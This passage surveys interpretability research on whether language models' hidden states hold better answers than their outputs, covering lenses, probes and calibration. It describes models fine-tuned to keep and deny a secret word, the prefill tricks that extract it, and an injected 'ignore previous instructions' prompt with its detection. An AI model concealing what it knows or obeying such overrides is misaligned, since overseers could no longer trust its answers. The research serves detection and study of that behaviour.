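Researchers have found a number of cases where a model's hidden states contain a better answer than the one it gives, not just a better estimate of how sure it should be. These cases correspond to the "deception" category in *Cognitive Dissonance*. Researchers have mostly found them by creating conditions that push a model towards a wrong answer. They have usually measured how often the internal answer is right, or how well a readout ranks right answers above wrong ones, but have seldom tested whether the readout's probabilities are calibrated.

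### False examples in the prompt

A language model tends to continue the pattern in its prompt, even if the pattern is wrong. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used this tendency to mislead 11 models. They showed each model up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and then a new case. Some prompts had the right labels. In others, the researchers swapped them, so that every positive review had the label "Negative" and every negative one "Positive".

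GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 examples with false labels than after 40 with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the particular wrong label that fit the false pattern.

The researchers then decoded every layer with the logit lens. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same after correct and false examples. It diverged sharply at what they call a critical layer, which in GPT-J lies between layers 13 and 14 of 28 for all but two datasets. After that layer, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. The table shows the results of removing the late layers, or only parts of them. Removing all of GPT-J's layers after 16 is the same as decoding layer 16 with the logit lens.

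| Accuracy, average of 14 tasks | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False labels**, full model | 42.0% | 37.4% | 45.2% |
| Without the late layers | 44.6% | 47.7% | 46.1% |
| Without late attention only | 46.1% | 47.6% | 44.4% |
| Without late feed-forward networks only | 42.9% | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| **Right labels**, full model | 54.2% | 65.5% | 61.7% |
| Without the late layers | 53.7% | 64.0% | 62.2% |

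The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the effect is clear in GPT-J, weaker in GPT2-XL and indistinguishable from chance in GPT-NeoX. In GPT-J, almost all of the gain comes from removing attention in the late layers, which can carry information forward from the earlier examples.

Each attention layer has several heads that draw on earlier tokens independently. Halawi and colleagues searched for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new case. They picked the five strongest in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, using a toy task in which the model sorts words into vegetables, sports and animals. On that task, these heads raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than the logit of the correct label, while randomly chosen heads made no difference on average. Removing the five heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correctly and falsely labeled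 examples over the other 14 tasks, and hardly affected accuracy when the labels were correct.

This is stronger evidence than a successful probe would be, because nobody trained the logit lens on the answers and the experiment identifies components that help replace a right answer with a wrong one.

It is less clear whether GPT-J has knowledge that its output doesn't reflect. In a text that has already labelled many positive reviews as negative, the next positive review will probably get the same false label, so the output can predict the text correctly while mislabelling the review. The middle layers' answer may also be close to what the model would output without any examples, since the labels have little influence before the critical layer. Another of the paper's tests fits this explanation. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", which only the examples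 connect to reviews, the middle layers were no more accurate than chance after false examples. If this explanation is right, deleting the examples would be enough to get the better answer from the output.

### What "calibrated accuracy" means

The table reports what Halawi and colleagues call "calibrated accuracy", but this doesn't measure whether probabilities are calibrated. Models often favour one label whatever the input, so Halawi and colleagues adjust the threshold for each label. With two labels, an answer counts as correct if the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the whole dataset. With $k$ labels, the threshold is the $(k-1)/k$ quantile of the label's probabilities.

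Suppose we decode a layer's predictions about whether pairs of sentences have the same meaning, and half of the pairs do. The probability of "True" is 80% for every pair that matches and 70% for every pair that doesn't. With the usual threshold of 50%, every prediction is "True" and half are right. "Calibrated accuracy" uses the median probability as the threshold instead. The median here lies between 70% and 80%, so calibrated accuracy is 100%. The probabilities are still poor, with a Brier score of 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

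The correction requires the probabilities for a whole dataset and the knowledge that the classes are balanced. Without it, predictions from GPT-J's early layers are noisier and sometimes no better than chance, but stopping before the final layer still beats the full model on most datasets. The result also depends on how the prompt is worded. When the prompt contains false examples, accuracy rises and then falls across the layers for ten of 15 phrasings of the film review task. Four phrasings don't show this pattern, and one works badly even with correct examples.

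The paper reports no Brier scores, log scores or reliability diagrams. These would show whether the predictions decoded from layer 16 give the better answers high probability or only slightly favour them. Scoring the probabilities would also help because accuracy can understate the information in the output. On a two-label task, a model that followed the false pattern perfectly would get every answer wrong, yet anyone who knew about the swap could reverse its answers and get every one right. Scoring the output after a recalibration that allows such reversals would reveal that information. If the middle layer still had the better log score after the same kind of recalibration, its readout would contain information about the true label that the output's probabilities lack.

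### The tuned lens, injected instructions and newer models

The logit lens works badly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. On a task with three possible labels for how two sentences are related, accuracy after false examples peaked at around 40% to 45% at an earlier layer and fell to chance at the output. The peak is only 7 to 12 points above chance, so the earlier layers are more accurate than the output but still unreliable. Belrose and colleagues used the same corrected accuracy as Halawi and colleagues, so this result also doesn't show whether the probabilities are calibrated.

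Direct instructions can have a similar effect to false examples. In a preliminary test, Halawi and colleagues prompted GPT-NeoX to ignore its previous instructions and output "NONE". Stopping at layer 20 gave better accuracy than running the whole model.

Belrose and colleagues told Pythia 12B to print a particular wrong answer, which reduced its accuracy on BoolQ from 67% to zero. They then recorded the tuned lens's log probability for each possible answer at every layer, and gave these numbers to a program that detects unusual cases. The program was trained only on normal prompts, but it separated normal from manipulated ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A simpler method, which measures how unusual a middle layer's hidden state is, did equally well on those five. Both methods detect unusual activity in the model, which is useful as a warning, but they don't reveal the right answer.

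*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect of false examples on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and on versions of both with extra training for early decoding. The newest of these models dates from 2024, and current models may respond differently.

Their method relies on the confidence of intermediate layers. The model answers at the first layer whose top label reaches a chosen probability $\lambda$. If no layer reaches it, the model answers without the examples or other context that the user supplied. The researchers set $\lambda$ with labelled data so that, on average,

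$$\text{error (early answer, with context)}-\text{error (full model, no context)}\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase in the error rate that they are willing to accept. This works even if the probabilities are miscalibrated, because the labelled data show which threshold is safe. But the method can't use every layer. Wynn and colleagues block early answers in the first half of the model because those layers are often overconfident in wrong ones.

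They also tested T5-Large, an older model, on questions with a helpful or misleading passage. It fell back on answering without the passage in 3.0% of the misleading cases and 0.9% of the helpful ones. When it fell back in misleading cases, the answer without the passage was better than the intermediate one 71% of the time. So even with a tuned threshold, the intermediate answer was often not the best one available.

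### Right answers that the model almost never gives

Gekhman and colleagues looked for better internal answers without misleading the model. By their definition, how well a model knows the answer to a question depends on a scoring rule $S$, which assigns a number to each possible answer. If $A$ is the set of right answers and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones, the model's knowledge of question $q$ is the share of pairs that the rule puts in the right order:

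$$K_q=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\right]$$

An external rule may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal rule may also use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal rule has a higher average $K$ than every external rule, by more than chance would explain.

$K$ resembles AUROC, but it only compares answers to the same question. A readout therefore cannot raise its $K$ score by detecting which questions are difficult, which the forecasting probe may be doing.

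Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all tuned to follow instructions, on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 64% of the questions, the samples didn't include the right answer from their database, so they added it. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers were right.

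The researchers compared three external rules: the probability of generating an answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal rule was a linear probe. They trained it on one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions, and chose the layer using a separate set of about 200 questions. They trained only on questions the model had answered correctly, so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than to recognise questions the model can't answer.

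The probe had a higher average $K$ than any external rule for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best external rule had a $K$ of 0.50, the probe would have 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best external rule in every case, and it explains why Llama's gap is small. Some knowledge that seems hidden when a model answers freely therefore appears in its output when someone asks it whether a given answer is right.

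The paper reports that all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. For 9% of all questions, the right answer never appeared in the samples, but the probe scored it above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it. Under stricter conditions, including a generation probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%. Luck can't account for this, because the questions about marriage have more than 200 distinct candidates on average, and random scores would put a single right answer first less than 1% of the time.

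The probe is much less impressive at answering questions. The models' normal answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised this to 23.7%, although the samples included a right answer for 44.3% of the questions. Adding the right answer to the samples when it was missing raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

### Ranking answers without calibrated probabilities

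One of the paper's examples shows that good ranking can occur alongside poor probabilities. Researchers asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
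| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe ranks all the answers correctly, but it gives "Volvo", a correct answer, a probability of only 8%. Its Brier score over the six answers is 0.190, only slightly better than the 0.222 from giving every answer a probability of one third. P(True) does worse than both, at 0.319. One question can't show whether a probe is calibrated, and Gekhman and colleagues report ranking and accuracy, not calibration.

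One reason to expect poor calibration is that half of the answers in the probe's training data were right, whereas wrong answers outnumber right ones by about 60 to one among the distinct answers the models produced. If nothing else changed, about 13% of the answers scored at 90% would be right. This error wouldn't affect how the probe ranks answers, and a fixed correction could remove it. A reliability diagram would show how large the error is, and a log score after recalibration would show how much information the probe adds to P(True).

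The definition requires an internal rule to beat every external rule, and no experiment can test them all. The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) came from a single prompt with no examples, so a fairer competitor would be a classifier trained on the same labels to combine the three external scores.

The researchers removed training facts that overlapped with the test, so the labels can't have taught the probe those answers. But the probe may have learned to favour names that look like real database entries over names that the model made up. The right answers in its training data matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes strange text more likely. In the Volvo example, however, the probe chose correctly among real companies. Adding spouses and authors from other questions as wrong candidates would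 test this more widely.

Gekhman and colleagues mention other limits. They used only one wording of each question, although their full definition of knowledge averages over many, and they didn't check whether the models knew related facts. Because the experiments needed so much computation, they tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters. A single mistake by the judge can also change whether a ranking counts as perfect.

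*MechELK* (2026) reports an even higher rate of hidden knowledge. It combines several methods for locating knowledge in hidden states, and reports finding it in 78.3% of cases where the model's output is wrong or evasive. To interpret this figure, we need to know how often the method indicates knowledge that the model doesn't have. That is hard to measure in an ordinary model because nobody has an independent record of what it knows, so some researchers build models whose knowledge they can control.

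### Models that give "Bob" wrong answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes 96 quirky models, made by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 12 tasks. Each quirky model learned to answer correctly if the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake if it mentions "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. In the sentiment task, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

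The researchers trained linear probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. On questions where the two disagree, probes on the middle layers mostly continued to give the right answers. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the output and gave Bob's answers instead.

In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. This imitates cases where people can check simple answers but not difficult ones. The best probe used the hidden states for both possible answers to each question and had an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers had 0.53, and one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts had 0.87. The best probe recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the training and test questions weren't restricted by difficulty.

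The late layers still encode the right answer. At the last layer, a probe trained with the right labels on Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. But a probe trained on Alice's prompts no longer recovers the answer reliably from Bob's at these layers. A middle layer can therefore give better answers than a late one without containing more information.

The addition task is an easy case for finding the truth, because the model probably has to compute the true sum before applying Bob's rule. The sentiment task doesn't require the true answer, since the model only needs to check for certain words. The best probe recovered 81% of the difference on addition and 92% on sentiment, so the method doesn't depend on the model computing the false answer from the true one.

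The result also depends on which questions are used and how the prompts are worded. Contrast-Consistent Search recovered 54% on average when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used all questions, even though its supposed advantage was that it could learn from unlabelled questions. For Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts lowered the share Contrast-Consistent Search recovered from 67% to about zero, while the best probe only fell from 87% to 83%.

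The main results are AUROCs and shares calculated from them, so they don't show whether the probes' probabilities are calibrated on Bob's hard questions. Suppose the output gives a statement a 95% chance of being true and a probe gives it 30%. Choosing between them requires knowing how often such statements are true when the probe gives 30%. Researchers could normally learn this from labelled answers, but the experiment imitates a case in which nobody can label the hard questions. Brier scores and reliability diagrams on Bob's hard questions would show whether a probability scale learned from Alice's easy questions is still accurate on them.

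### Models that keep a secret

A quirky model gives the right answer when the name in the prompt changes, but other models have been trained never to reveal theirs. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, each with its own secret word. They trained each model to give hints about its word without ever saying it, and to deny the word even if the user guesses correctly. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to imitate.

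To find the word, the researchers applied the logit lens to layer 32 while the model was giving hints. They averaged each word's probability over the whole response and excluded words the model had written. They chose this layer because secret words often appeared there. In one model, the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37. Such peaks often occurred at words like "a" or "the", where the secret word could come next.

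| Method | Found the word in a single trial | Found it at least once in ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 2.4% | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns of the game | 57.5% | 70% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 54.5% | 95% |
| Logit lens, top word | 16.5% | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 35% | 75% |

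The logit lens identifies the unstated word far more often than asking the model directly does, but less often than a second model that reads the hints in the first model's output. That output doesn't include the word, but it contains most of the information needed to guess it.

These figures are hit rates. The lens's probabilities estimate what comes next in the text, so they can't be read directly as the chance that a word is the secret. Someone investigating an unknown model would want to know that chance, because the top word is wrong in more than 80% of trials. A reliability diagram could show whether words with a high average probability are usually the secret. If they are, the investigator could act on those words and ignore the rest, and the lens would be more useful than its hit rate suggests.

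A follow-up by the same group, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), adds two kinds of secret. One model gives advice that fits the user's gender but denies knowing it. Another, based on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, follows an encoded instruction in the prompt and refuses to reveal it. A small language model, acting as the auditor, tries to guess the secret with or without words extracted from the hidden states.

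When the secret-keeping models answered ordinary questions, the logit lens improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Logit lens output from the original models, before fine-tuning, generally didn't help, so the improvement came from what the models had learned in fine-tuning. But the most successful method, which needed no access to hidden states, was to start the model's answer with words such as "My secret is". This revealed the gender or the instruction more than 90% of the time.

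The researchers also found that their training data could make secrets too easy to read. In an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word and gender models only on examples related to the secret. This made the hidden states point towards the secret far more than they otherwise would, so methods that read those states looked unrealistically good at recovering the secret word. The final version adds ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

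With this change, reading the hidden states largely failed to reveal the secret word when someone asked for it directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the word, but must retrieve it to give a hint. Failing to decode the word during a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

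## What a calibration gap shows about knowledge

A calibration gap is a difference in calibration between a readout of a model's hidden states and what the model outputs or states about the same questions. Most published comparisons find that the readout is better calibrated. But a gap can appear even if the readout contains no extra information about which answers are right, and the lack of a gap doesn't rule out a lot of extra information. Even when the readout does contain extra information, the model may not use it.

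### When recalibration closes the gap

Recalibration makes the same adjustment to every question with the same output, so it can't add information about a particular question. If the recalibrated output scores as well as the readout on new questions, the original gap is no evidence that the readout contains extra information. This probably applies to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a forecasting model whose probe was much better calibrated than its stated probabilities but ranked answers no better.

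The recalibration has to be flexible enough, because a simple method can leave a gap that a more flexible one removes. On exam questions, an intermediate layer of the multilingual model Aya still had an advantage over the output after temperature scaling, but not after isotonic regression.

However, equal scores don't prove that the readout has nothing to add. Suppose the output gives 80% on half of a set of questions and 60% on the other half. The readout also gives 80% on half and 60% on half, but it splits the questions differently, so that each of the four combinations covers a quarter of them. The model is right 90% of the time where both give 80%, 70% where they differ, and 50% where both give 60%. The output and the readout are then both perfectly calibrated, each with a Brier score of 0.20, but combining them can improve the score to 0.19.

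### Extra information without a gap

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. Its output gives every answer a probability of 0.7, and 700 answers are right. An internal readout gives 0.9 to 500 of the answers, of which 450 are right, and 0.5 to the other 500, of which 250 are right. Both have an ECE of zero, so there is no calibration gap. But their Brier scores differ:

$$\text{output: } 0.7\times 0.3=0.21$$

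$$\text{readout: } \tfrac12(0.9\times 0.1)+\tfrac12(0.5\times 0.5)=0.17$$

The table also shows an overconfident version of the readout, which gives 0.99 instead of 0.9 and 0.6 instead of 0.5.

| | Output | Readout | Overconfident readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.7 | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.99 or 0.6 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.179 |
| Log score | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.592 |
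| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The output and the first readout have no calibration loss, so they differ only in grouping loss. On the log score, this difference equals the information about correctness that the readout adds to the output, 0.102 nats (0.147 bits) per question. If the model answered only the questions to which the readout assigns 0.9, its accuracy would rise from 70% to 90%.

The overconfident readout is worse calibrated than the output but has better Brier and log scores. A researcher who compared only the ECEs would conclude that the output was the better predictor.

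### Why the claim needs a limited reader

It isn't surprising that hidden states contain information the output lacks, because the model computes the output from them. The last hidden state at a token depends only on the earlier layers' states at that token and the ones before it. Someone who could compute anything from those states could run the remaining layers and then do whatever a reader of the last layer would do. In information theory this is the data processing inequality. If $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $Y$ is the truth, then for every layer $\ell$

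$$I(Y;h_{L,t})\;\le\;I(Y;h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,t})\;\le\;I(Y;\text{text})$$

A decoder with no limits on what it can compute, reading all the positions at an earlier layer, therefore never does worse than one reading the last layer. This isn't guaranteed for a decoder that reads a single position, because attention may later bring in information from other tokens.

A claim about a model's latent knowledge is informative only if it limits what the reader decoding the hidden states can compute. The text of an exam question determines its right answer, so a reader without limits could answer every question from the text alone. It could also decode every answer from the hidden states of a model with random weights, as long as different questions produce different states, so by this standard that model would contain all the answers too.

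Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a limit on the reader's computing power. They give the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone without that power.

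Their definition starts with a set $\mathcal V$ of prediction rules that the reader may use. The remaining uncertainty is the best log score that any of these rules can achieve, and the usable information is the improvement over predicting without $X$:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\ln f[X](Y)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

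The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the reader gets no input. The set $\mathcal V$ must let the reader ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If it contains only logistic classifiers, $I_{\mathcal V}$ measures how much the best linear probe improves on a constant probability.

Computation can increase usable information, but not mutual information. Suppose a hidden state at layer 10 contains two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the model's answer is right exactly when they match. No weighted sum of the two separates right answers from wrong ones, so the best linear probe gives 0.5 every time. If layer 11 multiplies the numbers, a linear probe there can predict every outcome. The usable information for linear probes has then risen from zero to 0.693 nats.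 *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this kind of processing makes existing information easier to use without creating new information.

The same hidden state can therefore support different conclusions, depending on $\mathcal V$. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes the choice of $\mathcal V$ as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, and notes that researchers disagree about whether probes should be simple or complex. A good reason to prefer simple probes for claims about knowledge is that a sufficiently powerful probe could extract the question from the hidden state and compute the answer itself, so its success wouldn't show that the model knew the answer. Simple probes also need less data, since the error bound that Xu and colleagues derive grows with the complexity of $\mathcal V$. However, a linear probe can miss what a model encodes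 nonlinearly.

### Testing what a probe can memorise

Even a simple probe may succeed by memorising its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, using probes that identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. Because the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

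| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real task, but the large network learns random labels nearly as well. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

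Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identities being easier to read there. A correctness probe might similarly do better at one layer because the question's topic is easier to recognise there.

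*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to a similar problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers insert it into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. At the layers in the main analysis, all 50 probes beat this second control, so they must detect something besides position. The average margin in AUROC was 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

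Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that hidden states can't encode random labels. If a hidden state identifies the word, any good method should be able to learn the word's label from it. In the paper, the method that was most selective on other tests reached 74% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. This goes too far for correctness probes, because random labels can show that a probe hasn't merely memorised its examples, but they don't rule out real patterns that have little to do with knowledge, such as a model being better at geography than chemistry. Researchers have to check for those patterns directly. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*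 (2026) does this for prompt length, which by itself predicts whether a model will solve a programming problem. It removes the linear effect of length from each of the 2,560 entries of the hidden state and compares the resulting probe with one given only the length.

### Information that the model may not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), models have to report the value of one of several competing variables. In one setting, a linear probe on the last layer identified the right value in 73.9% of the trials where the model gave the wrong one, 37 times the chance rate. The paper describes the value as "present but not used". A probe can recover a value that the model fails to report, even from the last layer, because the probe learns its own weights, while the model has to use its unembedding.

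Conversely, failing to decode information from a model's hidden states doesn't prove that the model lacks or ignores it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* cites experiments with function vectors, which make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its hidden states. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output even though the logit lens, the tuned lens and a small neural-network probe all failed to recover the answer.

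*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes* also points out that training labels only select which function of a hidden state the probe computes and add no information to the state. But the choice of function can depend on facts the model doesn't represent, such as how often it gets chemistry questions right.

### Conditions for calling a representation a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for saying that a representation in a model is a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

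Accuracy means that what we decode should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. For degrees of belief, Herrmann and Levinstein require a good score under a strictly proper scoring rule. They also suggest testing calibration with claims that the model can't reasonably be sure of, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. Accuracy alone is not enough, because truth correlates with many other properties in any usable test, such as being easy to verify online. Their earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), found that existing truth probes failed on simple negations. The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

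Coherence requires the decoded probabilities to be consistent with one another. If the readout gives "Paris is in France" 95%, it should give the negation about 5%, and rephrasing the sentence shouldn't change the result much. Researchers can check this without knowing which claims are true. But a readout that tracks what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as one that tracks what is true, which is the weakness of methods like Contrast-Consistent Search that use coherence to find a readout.

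Uniformity requires the same way of decoding to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein say this condition is partly for our benefit, since we want to find out what a model believes on subjects where we have no labels. They also acknowledge weak evidence against uniformity, because the direction that separates true from false statements can differ even between closely related types of sentence. The failure of probes trained on TruthfulQA to work on other datasets is further evidence against it.

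A model uses a representation if it relies on it, as one would rely on a belief, to decide what to output. Suppose we ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If we change the hidden state so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it now recommends the newspaper, we have evidence of use. The difficulty is that the effect we should expect depends on the model's goal, because more accurate beliefs would help a model to deceive as well as to tell the truth.

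A calibration gap is only indirect evidence about accuracy, and it isn't evidence about anything else. A correctness probe estimates whether the model's answer is right, and a model could represent that without representing the right answer.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions with linear probes. In large models, they found strong accuracy and moderate coherence, and probes trained on diverse data yielded directions that worked across subjects. Changing hidden states along those directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Probes on single attention heads gave especially good results. They conclude that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts.

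In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that probes can settle the matter. A person may accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent. Acceptance also guides behaviour and has to be reasonably coherent, so a representation of what the model accepts could pass the same tests as a representation of what it believes. Philosophers distinguish acceptance from belief by changing the situation, since acceptance depends on what is at stake and belief should depend on the evidence. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study behaviour across many contexts. They note that the evidence on whether models use the representations that probes find is still disputed.

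### Beliefs inferred from behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models because they thought behaviour offered too little evidence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, show that it can offer a lot. They asked models for 16 different responses in each of 500 cases, in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked for a probability in some prompts and for a decision or a bet in others.

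They then tested whether a single number $z$ for each case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$, their formula is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(z)=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

so a higher $z$ always makes the same decision more likely. To test the formula, they inferred $z$ from one group of responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked responses correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Less capable models did much worse. Using two numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

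They also found that a capable model's stated probability is a fairly good measure of $z$. This makes it less likely that a separate hidden belief drives the model's decisions in these tasks. The finding doesn't rule out hidden information that affects none of the 16 responses.

Behaviour can also reveal unstated information that a model does use. Suppose a model states a 30% risk for every patient in a group, but recommends tests more often for the patients who turn out to be ill. Its decisions must reflect information missing from its stated probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests for this by estimating $I(A;\theta\mid p)$, the information that a model's actions $A$ contain about the outcome $\theta$ once we know the stated probability $p$. If this quantity is zero, the model passes, but the paper compares passing to failing to disprove the stated belief rather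 than proving it.

### Adding the readout to the output

The same idea gives a direct test for extra information in a readout. We fit one predictor of the truth using only the output and another using the output and the readout, then compare their log scores on new questions. If $p$ is the output's probability, $r$ the readout's, and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes a number into a probability, the simplest versions are

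$$\hat p_1=\sigma\big(\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{logit}\,p\big)$$

$$\hat p_2=\sigma\big(\alpha'+\beta'\,\mathrm{logit}\,p+\gamma\,\mathrm{logit}\,r\big)$$

In the example with 1,000 questions, the first predictor gives 0.7 every time and the second gives 0.9 or 0.5, so the log score improves by 0.102. If the readout were only a rescaled copy of the output, the score would not improve.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues call this method conditional probing and show that it estimates usable information beyond a baseline. Their baseline was the meaning of a word without its context. When they subtracted the baseline's score from each layer's, ELMo's second layer seemed to add less information about parts of speech than its first, at 0.16 bits compared with 0.20. When the probe could use the baseline and the layer together, the values rose to 0.20 and 0.22. Most of the information the second layer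 had lost was already in the baseline, so subtraction understated what the layer added.

The combination has to be fitted because, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out, averaging two calibrated predictions doesn't generally give a calibrated one. In the 1,000-question example, a plain average of the output and readout probabilities is 0.8 on questions where 90% of the answers are right and 0.6 on questions where 50% are.

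Both predictors also need the same labelled data. If the probe trained on 2,000 labelled answers and the combination on another 500, the predictor that uses only the output should get all 2,500. It should also get everything else an outsider could see, such as the probabilities of all the options, the stated confidence, P(True), the question's topic and length, and any written reasoning. Extra inputs that contain nothing useful usually make predictions on new questions slightly worse, so a clear improvement is good evidence that the extra inputs are useful. The lack of an improvement may only mean that there was too little data.

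*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much the baseline matters. The study tests Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token, on logic questions that it answers after some written reasoning. An earlier version of the test read the hidden states just before the final answer line. By then, 56% of the usable answers already contained the correct conclusion, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.

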